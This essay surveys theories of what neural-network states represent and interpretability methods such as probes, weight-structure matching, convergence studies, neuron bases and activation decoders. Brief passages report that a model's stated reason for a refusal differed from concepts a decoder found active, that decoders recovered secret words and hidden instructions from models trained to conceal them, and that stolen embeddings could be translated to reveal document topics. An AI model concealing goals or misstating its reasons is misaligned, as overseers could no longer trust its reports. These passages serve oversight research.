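Even if hidden states can have content, we still need to work out which content they have. Imagine a cat flap with a camera and a small network that unlocks the flap whenever one hidden unit is active. Engineers trained the network on photographs of cats and dogs until the unit was active for every cat and no dog. None of the photographs showed a raccoon. One night a raccoon comes to the door and the unit becomes active, unlocking the flap. Either the unit means "cat" and has misrepresented the raccoon, or it means "cat or raccoon" and has represented it correctly.

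The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It defeats the simple theory that a state means whatever reliably causes it. If raccoons reliably activate the unit, on that theory raccoons are part of what it means. So is anything else that reliably activates it, which means the unit could hardly ever be wrong.

A probe doesn't solve the problem. The labels "cat" and "cat or raccoon" agree on every one of the engineers' photographs, so training a probe on either would give the same weights. If a researcher adds photographs of raccoons, the probe for "cat or raccoon" will be more accurate, because the unit responds to both animals. Choosing the label a probe predicts best would therefore count the unit's errors as part of its meaning.

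### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan, who has developed her theory since the 1980s, explains what a state means by looking at the part of the system that acts on it, which philosophers call the state's consumer. She takes her notion of function from biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and reproduced, so pumping is the heart's function. For Millikan, a state means the condition that its consumer has needed, over its history, to perform its function.

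A standard example is the frog, which snaps its tongue at any small, dark, moving object, including pellets that experimenters throw. The tongue and stomach perform their function only if the object is food. On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers the snap therefore means something like "food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. This is so even though the frog can't tell food from pellets, and however often such a state is wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that an animal may be better off with many false alarms about predators, because missing a single predator could kill it.

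In the cat flap, the lock is the consumer. During training, activating the unit reduced the network's error only when the photograph showed a cat. The rest of the network depended on that condition, so Millikan's theory suggests that the unit means "cat" and that its activation for the raccoon is a mistake.

Millikan's theory may read too much of a consumer's needs into what a state represents. Paul Pietroski made this objection in a 1992 article, using an invented species called the kimus. A mutation gives some kimus the ability to see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the trait spreads. The kimus needed to get away from snorfs, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that their response to red means something like "no snorfs this way", even though a kimu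 might not recognise a snorf if it met one. Pietroski thought it obvious that the state is about red.

Other philosophers, including Karen Neander, put more weight on the mechanism that produces the state and on what that mechanism acquired the ability to respond to. Suppose the unit responds to pointed ears and a furry face, and a raccoon at night shows both. The detector has then done what training shaped it to do. Harding notes that philosophers with this kind of view usually deny that a state misrepresents when the mechanism works properly and only the environment is unfavorable. On this account, the unit means something like "furry face with pointed ears", so it represents the raccoon correctly.

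### Functions acquired in training

Nicholas Shea's theory, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. A state represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps explain how the system performs its task. The correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason, which rules out coincidences. Harding considers a probe's success on new inputs good evidence of such a correlation, since a coincidence would not carry over to them.

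If the task is to unlock the flap for cats, the unit's correlation with cats explains its successes. None of the successes in training involved a raccoon, so adding "or raccoon" doesn't improve the explanation. Shea's theory therefore also favours "cat", and the unit's response to the raccoon is a mistake. But other correlations explain the successes too. The unit's correlation with furry faces and pointed ears explains them in more detail, and the raccoon has both. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand that a theory of content remove every such ambiguity, because they see these theories as tools for scientific explanation.

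A more serious difficulty for artificial networks is saying what the task is. Two engineers could start with the same random weights and the same photographs, with every cat marked 1 and every dog marked 0. The first wants a flap that admits only cats. The second runs an animal shelter and wants to admit cats and raccoons, but has no photographs of raccoons. Training gives them identical networks. If admitting a raccoon is a mistake for the first network and not for the second, the difference lies entirely in what the engineers wanted, so the content is derived. If a unit has the same content in both networks, nothing in their training favours "cat" over "cat or raccoon" as that content. The second conclusion seems more reasonable. The first engineer can reasonably complain about her flap, but the unit has no determinate content that would make its response to the raccoon an error.

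A richer history can settle the question. If the training photographs had included raccoons marked 0, training would have adjusted the unit not to respond to them, and any remaining response to a raccoon would be an error. If the raccoons had been marked 1, the response would be correct. Selection can also happen after training, when customers return flaps that let in raccoons and the company keeps only the designs that don't. Harding mentions that such selection acts on populations of language models, because less successful ones quickly fall out of use.

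Developers train language models first to predict text and then to satisfy other objectives, and users prompt them to do tasks that no developer trained them for. Harding considers it unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt stabilises a function in Shea's sense. A model's states may also track features that matter for its training but match no human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière call such contents "alien". The unit in the cat flap might mean something other than "cat" or "cat or raccoon", and a researcher who tries only those two labels would not discover it.

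Theories that rely on history have the surprising consequence that two identical models can differ in content. *The Vector Grounding Problem* illustrates this with a "Swamp LLM", a language model whose random initial weights happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. The two models give the same output for every prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the states of the accidental model have no content, because no process selected them for anything and there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs errors. Even a little further training would start to change this.

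Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both models, so no experiment on frozen weights can detect the difference in content. Their histories also don't help predict what either model will do next. On these theories, a model's history sets the standard by which some occurrences of a state count as mistakes, and researchers have to get that standard from training records.

### Efficient coding

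A different approach draws on communication engineering. Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, argues that representations are signals whose purpose is to transmit information, and that a system adapted for this purpose should transmit it efficiently. An efficient code is hard to build, so finding one is good evidence that selection or learning shaped the system to communicate. A correlation is weak evidence of this because correlations are everywhere.

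Martínez measures efficiency by three costs. Rate is the number of bits the signals use. Distortion is a score for how badly the result at the receiving end suits the situation, like the loss in machine learning. Complexity is the amount of computation needed to encode and decode. A system can usually reduce one cost only by increasing another. For reporting the tosses of a fair coin, Shannon's theory gives the exact trade-off between the first two. If D is the share of tosses reported wrongly, from 0 to ½, the lowest possible rate in bits per toss is

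R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Perfect reports require 1 bit per toss. If 11% of the reports are allowed to be wrong, half a bit per toss is enough, and if half are allowed to be wrong, the sender doesn't need to send anything. A system that used a full bit per toss and still got 11% wrong would be wasting half its capacity.

Martínez cites a biological example from Palmer and colleagues, who studied ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye. The cells keep the information about the past that helps predict the future and discard much of the rest, and they do this nearly as well as is theoretically possible. Palmer and colleagues concluded that the cells represent the future state of what the eye sees. Complexity matters in later areas of the visual pathway, which put information from the retina into a form that a simple decoder can read.

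This approach can explain why the cat flap admits raccoons. Suppose that out of every 100 visitors 50 are cats, 49 are dogs and one is a raccoon. The present network could be compared with a more complex one that distinguishes raccoons from cats:

| Network | Bits per visitor | Wrong decisions if only cats should enter | Wrong decisions if cats and raccoons should enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present one, active for cats and raccoons | about 1 | 1 in 100 | 0 |
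| More complex one, active for cats only | 1 | 0 | 1 in 100 |

Whether letting the raccoon in is a mistake depends on which decisions the distortion score penalises. If only cats should enter, it is a mistake, though perhaps one worth tolerating to keep the network simple, but if raccoons should enter too, it isn't. Martínez acknowledges that if researchers could choose this score freely, any system would be efficient by some score. He therefore expects natural selection or another form of reinforcement to determine the score, and accepts that this makes his theory a version of teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from functions. Efficiency may show that a state is a signal, but the signal's meaning depends on the history of selection or reinforcement, which Millikan and Shea also rely on.

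The test may also be too strict for artificial networks. A language model's activation at the last token determines the entire prompt, which is far more information than the model needs to predict one word. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks with spare capacity also keep information their task doesn't require. Such networks are wasteful by Martínez's first measure, though some of their states may still have content.

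### Three criteria and their tests

Harding set out to test conditions that most of these theories share rather than choose between them. Probes help test each of her three criteria: information, use and misrepresentation.

Activations carry information about a property if a probe can use them to predict that property for new inputs. Harding adds that a single activation carries no information on its own, because a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. She therefore measures the information in a single activation relative to a particular probe, by how certain the probe's prediction is. If the probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.99, the activation carries a lot of information relative to that probe, and if it assigns 0.5, the activation carries none, whether or not "plural" is correct.

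To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding lets probes stand in for the later layers, because nobody knows exactly how those layers decode it. The plausible stand-ins are accurate probes that are linear and no larger than necessary, though she treats both restrictions as provisional. The experimenter changes the activation so that all these probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties keep their predictions. The network uses the information if its output then gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it relied on whether the subject was singular or plural, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also be worse if the sentence required the present tense, but it would suggest that the experimenter had disturbed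 the information about tense instead.

**Misrepresentation.** The experimenter now takes an input that the network gets wrong and moves the activation until the probes' predictions are closer to the correct label, again without affecting other properties. If the output improves in the expected way, the activation had misrepresented the property. For the model that classified "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, she would move the activation so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, the model should assign the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

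Real experiments can only approximate these ideals. An experimenter can train several plausible probes, but not all of them. Tucker and colleagues proposed training probes with random parts of the activation set to zero, which makes the probes more likely to use every place where the network stores the property. The experimenter also can't check every other property. Harding recommends checking a long list of them and comparing the effects with those of random changes of the same size, to see how much disturbance is normal.

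The third test explains both successes and failures, and it helps locate the failures. If correcting the activation at one layer corrects the output, the fault probably arose at that layer or before it. If the output stays wrong, the fault may lie in how later layers use the information. The first two tests can't distinguish these cases, because a state can carry information and influence the output even if there is no fact about when it is wrong.

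But the test needs a correct label and a way of scoring the output, and the experimenter supplies both. At the cat flap, she could change the raccoon's activation so that probes for "cat" output "no", and the flap would stay locked. This is an improvement if only cats should enter, but if raccoons should enter too, the original output was right. Harding takes the task as given to avoid having to solve the problem of intrinsic content first. A positive result therefore means that the activation misrepresents something relative to that task.

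The test can also be ambiguous when the task is clear. Suppose BERT chooses "go" after "The boy that holds the keys", and moving the activation towards "singular" changes the verb to "goes". If the activation represented the number of the latest noun, "keys", it was correct, and the experimenter has introduced one error to cancel another. To test for this, she should check that her change doesn't affect the output of probes for the latest noun's number. If it doesn't, it is much more plausible that the activation had misrepresented the number of the subject. But if probes for the subject's number and the latest noun's number respond to the same direction, she can't change the output of one without changing the other. Harding accepts that in some cases of this kind there may be no fact about which of the two properties the activation represents.

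### From beliefs to goals

Believing that a cat is outside and wanting to keep dogs out are propositional attitudes. Each combines a proposition with an attitude towards it, such as belief or desire. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes that researchers should try to identify the attitudes of AI systems and log them over time. He considers probing useful but sees two limitations. Probing rests on information more than on use, whereas content depends on both according to most theories. It also doesn't extend easily from beliefs to goals.

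The second limitation arises from a difference between beliefs and goals. A belief is supposed to match the facts, so a researcher can label inputs according to the facts and look for an activation that varies with them, as truth probes do. A goal is supposed to change the facts or keep them as they are, so it needn't correlate with anything in the input. For example, a system can have the goal of keeping dogs out even when no dog is in sight. Researchers could train several networks to pursue different goals and use those goals as labels, but the labels would record the goals the researchers tried to instil, which may not be the ones the networks acquired.

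Goals should be easier to recognise by their effects. If a state represents the goal of keeping dogs out, changing it should affect what the system does when a dog appears, but not whether it recognises the dog. To test this, a researcher has to change the state in many different situations. A probe might help her decide where to intervene, but its accuracy would be weak evidence that she had found a goal.

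### What counts as evidence

Neuroscientists also disagree about how much evidence it takes to call a state a representation. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the usual evidence into four kinds. With s for the feature of interest, r for the neural response and n for other features, they define the first three as follows:

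sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. Invariance is high if other features explain little of the remaining variation. Functionality means that later processes in the brain use the response. The strongest evidence for functionality comes from interventions. Salzman and colleagues, for example, stimulated monkey neurons that respond to one direction of motion, and the monkeys then reported that direction more often.

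A probe's accuracy measures only sensitivity. Pohl and colleagues use the example of apples to show how misleading this can be. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can avoid this by including apples that are green when ripe. Their scheme, like probing, applies most easily to representations of how things are. Pohl and colleagues set aside goals and imaginings, which can occur whatever the state of the world.

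These are the scores for the unit in the cat flap, with the same 100 visitors as before:

| Proposed feature | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Cat or raccoon | 1 | 1 |

The unit scores higher for "cat or raccoon", on which it is never wrong. A feature defined as whatever activates the unit always gets a perfect score. Functionality doesn't distinguish the two descriptions, because the unit unlocks the flap in both cases. Pohl and colleagues do allow for errors. Someone who knows little about trees may represent a tree as a beech when it isn't one, and the representation may still be more sensitive to species than to anything else. But a researcher can reach that conclusion only by leaving features like "beech, or tree that this person takes for a beech" off the list of candidates, and the four measures don't require her to do that.

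John Krakauer and William Ramsey object that this standard is too low. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey respond to a 2024 version of the scheme by arguing that neuroscientists could explain and predict just as much by treating these neural states as "causal mediators", links in a chain from stimulus to behaviour. A gun's firing pin illustrates the worry. It moves only when someone pulls the trigger, whoever pulls it, and its movement makes the gun fire. It would do well on all four kinds of evidence, but there is no need to say that it represents the trigger. Krakauer and Ramsey want the standard to depend on how higher-level computations consume the state.

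Pohl and colleagues have a partial defence, because they present the four dimensions as a way of organising evidence and don't claim that high scores are sufficient. The objection still applies to anyone who treats high scores as sufficient. The unit in the cat flap is little more than a firing pin, since it only opens a lock. Othello-GPT's board states are better candidates for representations. When Nanda and colleagues changed a single disc in these states, the network's predictions changed in the various ways the rules required for the new position. Describing the states as a board explains this pattern much more briefly than listing what each one causes. Later processing also matters for relations between states, which, according to Mallory in *Representation in LLMs*, represent relations between things only if the network has operations that use them.

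Ramsey argued in 2007 that neuroscientists misuse the word "represents" when they say that a neuron in the visual cortex represents an edge. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) defends the practice, arguing that it justifies neuroscientists in focusing on the edge, a distant cause, and ignoring the many causes between the edge and the neuron. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think it is too early to exclude simple detectors, because nobody yet knows which properties will matter in explanations of cognition. Both arguments support using the word freely in research, but neither provides a standard by which a detector could be wrong.

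Nina Poth and Annika Schuster think that AI researchers use an entirely different concept of representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon, they argue that representations in AI differ from those in cognitive science in their content, in their ability to misrepresent and in how systems use them. If so, someone who calls the cat flap's unit a representation of cats may mean only that a probe can recover "cat" from it, which leaves open whether the unit misrepresents the raccoon. In a discussion that The Transmitter (2025) published, the philosopher Rosa Cao accepted that researchers could use the word for such states, provided they don't then treat the states as mental representations and think they have explained something. Edouard Machery replied that neuroscientists do distinguish the two uses. Pohl and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since they report that neuroscientists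 are very uncertain about which findings count as evidence for a representation.

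## Structure and agreement between networks as a standard

On theories that derive content from a history of selection, a researcher who has only the network can't tell what a state stands for. A rival idea is that a state's relations to the network's other states determine its content. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the unit for 4 might closely resemble the unit for 9 and hardly resemble the unit for 0, and this pattern of resemblances might be unique to it. If such patterns identified every unit, a researcher could work out what each one stands for without a separate list of meanings.

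### Scrambled digit classifiers

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, came to this idea from the study of consciousness. The same bits can be a picture or a sound, but a brain state in which someone sees a red square can't equally well be an experience of a green triangle. If brain states alone determine experience, they must leave no doubt about their own interpretation. Lässig measures such doubt with conditional entropy:

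ambiguity = H(I | R)

Here R is the representation and I ranges over its possible interpretations. The uncertainty is about the code, whereas in probing it is about the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural. If ten interpretations are equally likely, the ambiguity is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and if only one is possible it is zero.

Lässig trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had ten output units, one for each digit. Lässig trained some networks in the ordinary way and others with dropout, which randomly disabled 20% of the hidden units during training, and left a control group untrained. Lässig then scrambled the order of the output units and tried to work out from the weights alone which unit stood for which digit.

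Each output unit has 50 incoming weights, one from each unit in the last hidden layer. The cosine similarity between two units' weights is 1 if the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Lässig computed this similarity for every pair of output units, giving a ten-by-ten table for each network, and averaged the tables of five reference networks whose units were in a known order. For each test network, a program tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten output units and kept the one that made the network's table closest to this average.

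In an invented example with three digits, the similarity in the reference is 0.6 between 4 and 9, 0.3 between 9 and 1, and 0.1 between 4 and 1. In the scrambled network, the similarity is 0.55 between units B and C, 0.25 between A and C, and 0.15 between A and B.

| Digits assigned to A, B, C | Sum of squared differences from the reference |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 | 0.0075 |
| 1, 9, 4 | 0.0475 |
| 4, 1, 9 | 0.1875 |
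| 4, 9, 1 | 0.2875 |
| 9, 1, 4 | 0.3475 |
| 9, 4, 1 | 0.4075 |

The first order fits best, so A stands for 1, B for 4 and C for 9.

Lässig also trained a decoder to name a unit's digit from the table of similarities, using 800 networks with known labels. These were the results for both methods, where guessing would get 10%:

| Training of the test networks | Matching to the reference | Trained decoder |
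|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | about 75% |
| Ordinary | 38% | about 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

The two kinds of trained network read digits about equally well. In the ordinary networks, the correct order often fitted only slightly better than many wrong orders. Lässig suggests that dropout prevents the network from relying on single hidden units, so the output units for similar digits have to share more of their inputs.

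When Lässig used only two of the ten output units, matching accuracy fell to chance (50%). Unit A is as similar to unit B as B is to A, so nothing in the table distinguishes them. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as Lässig added units. The same limit applies to larger networks wherever swapping two units would leave all the similarities unchanged.

### What the reference networks supply

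The five reference networks came with digit labels, so one might object that Lässig has brought in a decoder from outside. Lässig replies that an image format imposes a convention, whereas matching discovers a structure that is already in the networks. The structure does recur, even between networks with different hidden layers, but it doesn't include the digits' names. If a community wrote four with the shape "9" and nine with the shape "4", and labeled its reference networks accordingly, matching would pair up the same units, but the community would read "nine" where we read "four". Without labels, a researcher could still find the corresponding units in every network but couldn't say what any of them stood for.

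Codebreakers use a similar method on simple ciphers. Someone who knows that E is the most common letter in English can guess which symbol stands for E without a crib. Her knowledge of English comes from outside the message, though it isn't a codebook. Lässig's method likewise still depends on an outside standard. A researcher needs labels only for a few networks trained on the same task, rather than for each new network as with an ordinary probe.

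Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure H(I | R, C), where C is the context, such as the task and the kind of network. Lässig thinks researchers could also infer much of this context from the network. A classifier used the output weights to identify whether a network had been trained on digits or on pictures of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for ordinary ones. But it had been trained on labelled networks and only had to choose between two known options. The "universal decoder" Lässig envisages would presumably also need training on networks whose codes were already known.

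The method also succeeded where a code table exists. Engineers decide which output unit stands for which digit, so Lässig could check the answers. Engineers also fix the positions of pixels, and a similar experiment on input units recovered each pixel's distance from the centre of the image with an R² of up to 0.844. She couldn't check the answers for hidden units this way.

The 38% for ordinary networks is also hard to interpret as a measure of meaning. An output unit for 7 makes the network answer "7" about as reliably whether or not it was trained with dropout, so there is little reason to think the unit stands for 7 less definitely in an ordinary network. The score seems to measure how easily an outsider can recover the code from the similarities.

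### Coordinates relative to shared examples

Matching works only if separate training runs produce similar relations. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, observed that they often do. Two runs can give the same input quite different activations, but the angles between the activations for different inputs stay about the same. They therefore describe each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

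r(x) = (cos(h_x, h_a₁), cos(h_x, h_a₂), …)

Suppose a network has the activation (1, 0) for an anchor photograph of a cat, (0, 1) for one of a dog, and (0.8, 0.6) for a new photograph. The new photograph's relative coordinates are (0.8, 0.6). In a second network, whose activations are rotated by a quarter turn, the three activations are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). The relative coordinates are still (0.8, 0.6), so a probe that takes them as input works on both networks.

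Some changes to the activations do alter relative coordinates, though. Turning each activation (a, b) into (2a + b, a + b) would make them about (0.99, 0.98). The method therefore depends on the empirical regularity that training tends to produce rotations rather than distortions of this kind.

Moschella and colleagues tested the method on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word embeddings trained on different text. The average similarity between a word's two embeddings was 0.01 with the original numbers and 0.86 with 300 shared words as anchors. With the anchors, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word, but the lists of a word's ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only 34% to 39%. Moschella and colleagues also connected the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training. The method requires anchors known to correspond, such as the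 same words or translations of the same reviews.

A mathematical theory may explain part of the regularity. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) assume that a limited number of hidden variables z generate the data, such as which objects are in a picture. Under further assumptions, including that training finds the best possible solution, a classifier's activations are a linear function of those variables. In the simplest case, if one network computes Az and another computes Bz from the same z, the matrix BA⁻¹ translates the first code into the second. If only a few variables are active at a time, a second method can then separate them, but only "up to permutation", meaning that a researcher would get them in no particular order and would still have to find out what each one was.

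### Whether models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. If they are right, a probe for one model might transfer to almost any other. Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. They found the ten nearest neighbors of each picture in an image model and of its caption in a language model, then measured what share of the neighbors came from the same picture-caption pairs. The share was larger for better language models.

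Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this result depends on the small collection. With 1,024 pairs, the agreement between one image model and one language model was 0.135, against about 0.01 by chance. With 15 million pairs, it was 0.008. In a small collection, both models may select the same picture of a car because it is the only one. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement between two image models, or between two language models, stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also report that the upward trend levels off in newer language models.

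Other measures of similarity have a different flaw. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many of them rise with model size even when the activations are unrelated. Longer activation vectors produce more similarity by chance. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare (144 for two 12-layer models, 2,304 for two 48-layer models), and researchers usually report the most similar pair. To correct this, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which picture went with which caption, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling would normally produce. Most of the evidence for global convergence then disappeared. Models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were.

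Koepke and colleagues doubt that these are two separate findings, because in a collection of about a thousand items even an item's ten nearest neighbours are not very near. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the collapse in large collections to the fact that the ten nearest neighbours span a shorter distance there. They also argue that the competing hypotheses can differ because they use different criteria of agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet agreed on what models are supposed to converge to.

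Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, a measure based on all the pairwise similarities within each model. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made them less alike. Chance similarity may have inflated both figures, since CKA is one of the measures Gröger and colleagues corrected. But a high score doesn't prove that two networks have learned the same thing.

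Even complete agreement between networks wouldn't settle what their shared states mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence on similar internal structures isn't enough, and connects this to the disjunction problem. If ten companies trained cat-flap networks on the same photographs, all ten networks might have a unit that responds to both cats and raccoons. A researcher could use their agreement to help predict what an eleventh network will do, but not to determine whether all of them were mistaken about raccoons. Networks can also encode the same information when not all of them need it, as the two that Ravichander and colleagues probed for tense did.

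### Translation without matched pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between models' embeddings without using anchors. Each model turns a whole passage of text into a single embedding, which search engines use to find similar passages. The researchers trained their program, vec2vec, on a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts, so no embedding in one set had a counterpart in the other. The training favoured translations that a second network couldn't distinguish from the target model's real embeddings, that recovered the original embedding when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between texts.

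Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new texts and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one. The nearest candidate was correct in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. Some pairs were easy, because three of the models build on BERT and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. But vec2vec also reached 99% when translating from Granite to GTR, which build on different models and whose embeddings matched 0% of the time without translation.

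The translations worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. Translation from GTR to a third model, E5, was 84% accurate on passages like those in training, 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Their conjecture covers only models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, so it is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' doubts about text and images.

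This is the closest that anyone has come to reading a network's code from its structure alone. Someone who stole a database of embeddings could translate them into the second model's embeddings and learn what many of the documents were about, without access to the original model. But the thief has to know what kind of documents they are, such as English texts. She also needs the second model, because she identifies a topic by comparing the translated embedding with that model's embedding of the topic's name. The second model serves the same purpose as Lässig's labelled networks, and it can embed any word she chooses.

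### Neurons as a preferred basis

Regularities within a single network could also narrow down how it encodes information. Nonlinear units limit the ways an engineer can rewrite a layer without changing what the network computes, and in a transformer most of these units are the neurons in its MLP layers. These neurons would be natural units of meaning if each represented a single feature. Most researchers believed that each neuron instead helps represent several unrelated features, because of superposition, which lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

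In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of these in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Many neurons that seem to mix topics started with one and spread to others. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata says the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what one regards as a single job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

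Cammarata also reinterprets a famous piece of evidence for superposition. In an image network, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network stored the car feature this way so that later neurons could retrieve it. The pattern was real, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supply more systematic evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a newer Qwen model, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Another model, given only a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a much stronger result than a probe's success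 after training, because the description predicts the neuron's responses to new text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

The result may look less tidy in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone who understood each neuron would still have to work out how a great many of them combine.

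Even if neurons are readable, the activations that researchers usually probe need not be. Those activations come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, and its axes have no special status. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream even if the neurons are free of it. Neurons need no labelled examples, so they can replace probes for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text and found that they usually performed worse than trained classifiers.

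In Part 1 of the same work, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to text about a password-cracking program and to text about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, so it looks like a mixture only if its effect is ignored. The neuron can be said to stand for a name, based on its effect, or for a program or an evangelist, based on its causes, and its behaviour is equally predictable under either description.

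## Translating activations into ordinary language

Anyone who knows English can understand a sentence such as "this neuron makes the word 'John' more likely" and check whether it is true. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained language models to describe whole activations in plain English. These decoders seem to avoid the problem of the missing codebook, because English words already have public meanings.

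### Decoders that answer questions

In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced a task called LatentQA, in which a language model receives another model's activations and a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained general-purpose decoders for this task. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will describe. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, rescaled to the same length:

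h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The remaining layers then process the prompt as usual, and the oracle writes an answer. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The correct answers came from the text that produced the activations or from existing labels for it.

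Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The secret words did not appear in the prompts, and the oracles had never trained on activations from these modified models, so the activations must have carried some information about the words.

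### Predictive concept decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, reduce each activation to a short list of concepts before passing it to a decoder. An encoder compares each activation of Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 learned directions and keeps the 16 highest-scoring ones as concepts. The decoder, a copy of Llama with some additional weights, receives only these 16 concepts per token and a question. Because the encoder never receives the question, the concepts it keeps have to be useful for many different questions.

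The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on ordinary web text, in passages of 48 tokens. Llama processed the first 32 tokens, the encoder received the activations for the middle 16, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. The decoder was also tested on gender and age, which they had left out of this training, and eventually did about as well as a decoder that received the full activations.

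The encoder and decoder learn their code together, and the concepts get English labels only afterwards, from a program that summarises which texts activate each one. The short list of concepts makes the decoder's answers easier to trace. When Llama refused a harmful request, it typically cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability. Concepts labelled with liability were active, but this doesn't show that they caused the refusal. Some labels are less helpful. In one example where the correct answer was that the user was male, the relevant concepts were labelled with the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

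### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it into a code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built autoencoders at Anthropic whose code is English text. They start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the text and tries to rebuild the activation h. If ĥ is its attempt, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

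FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

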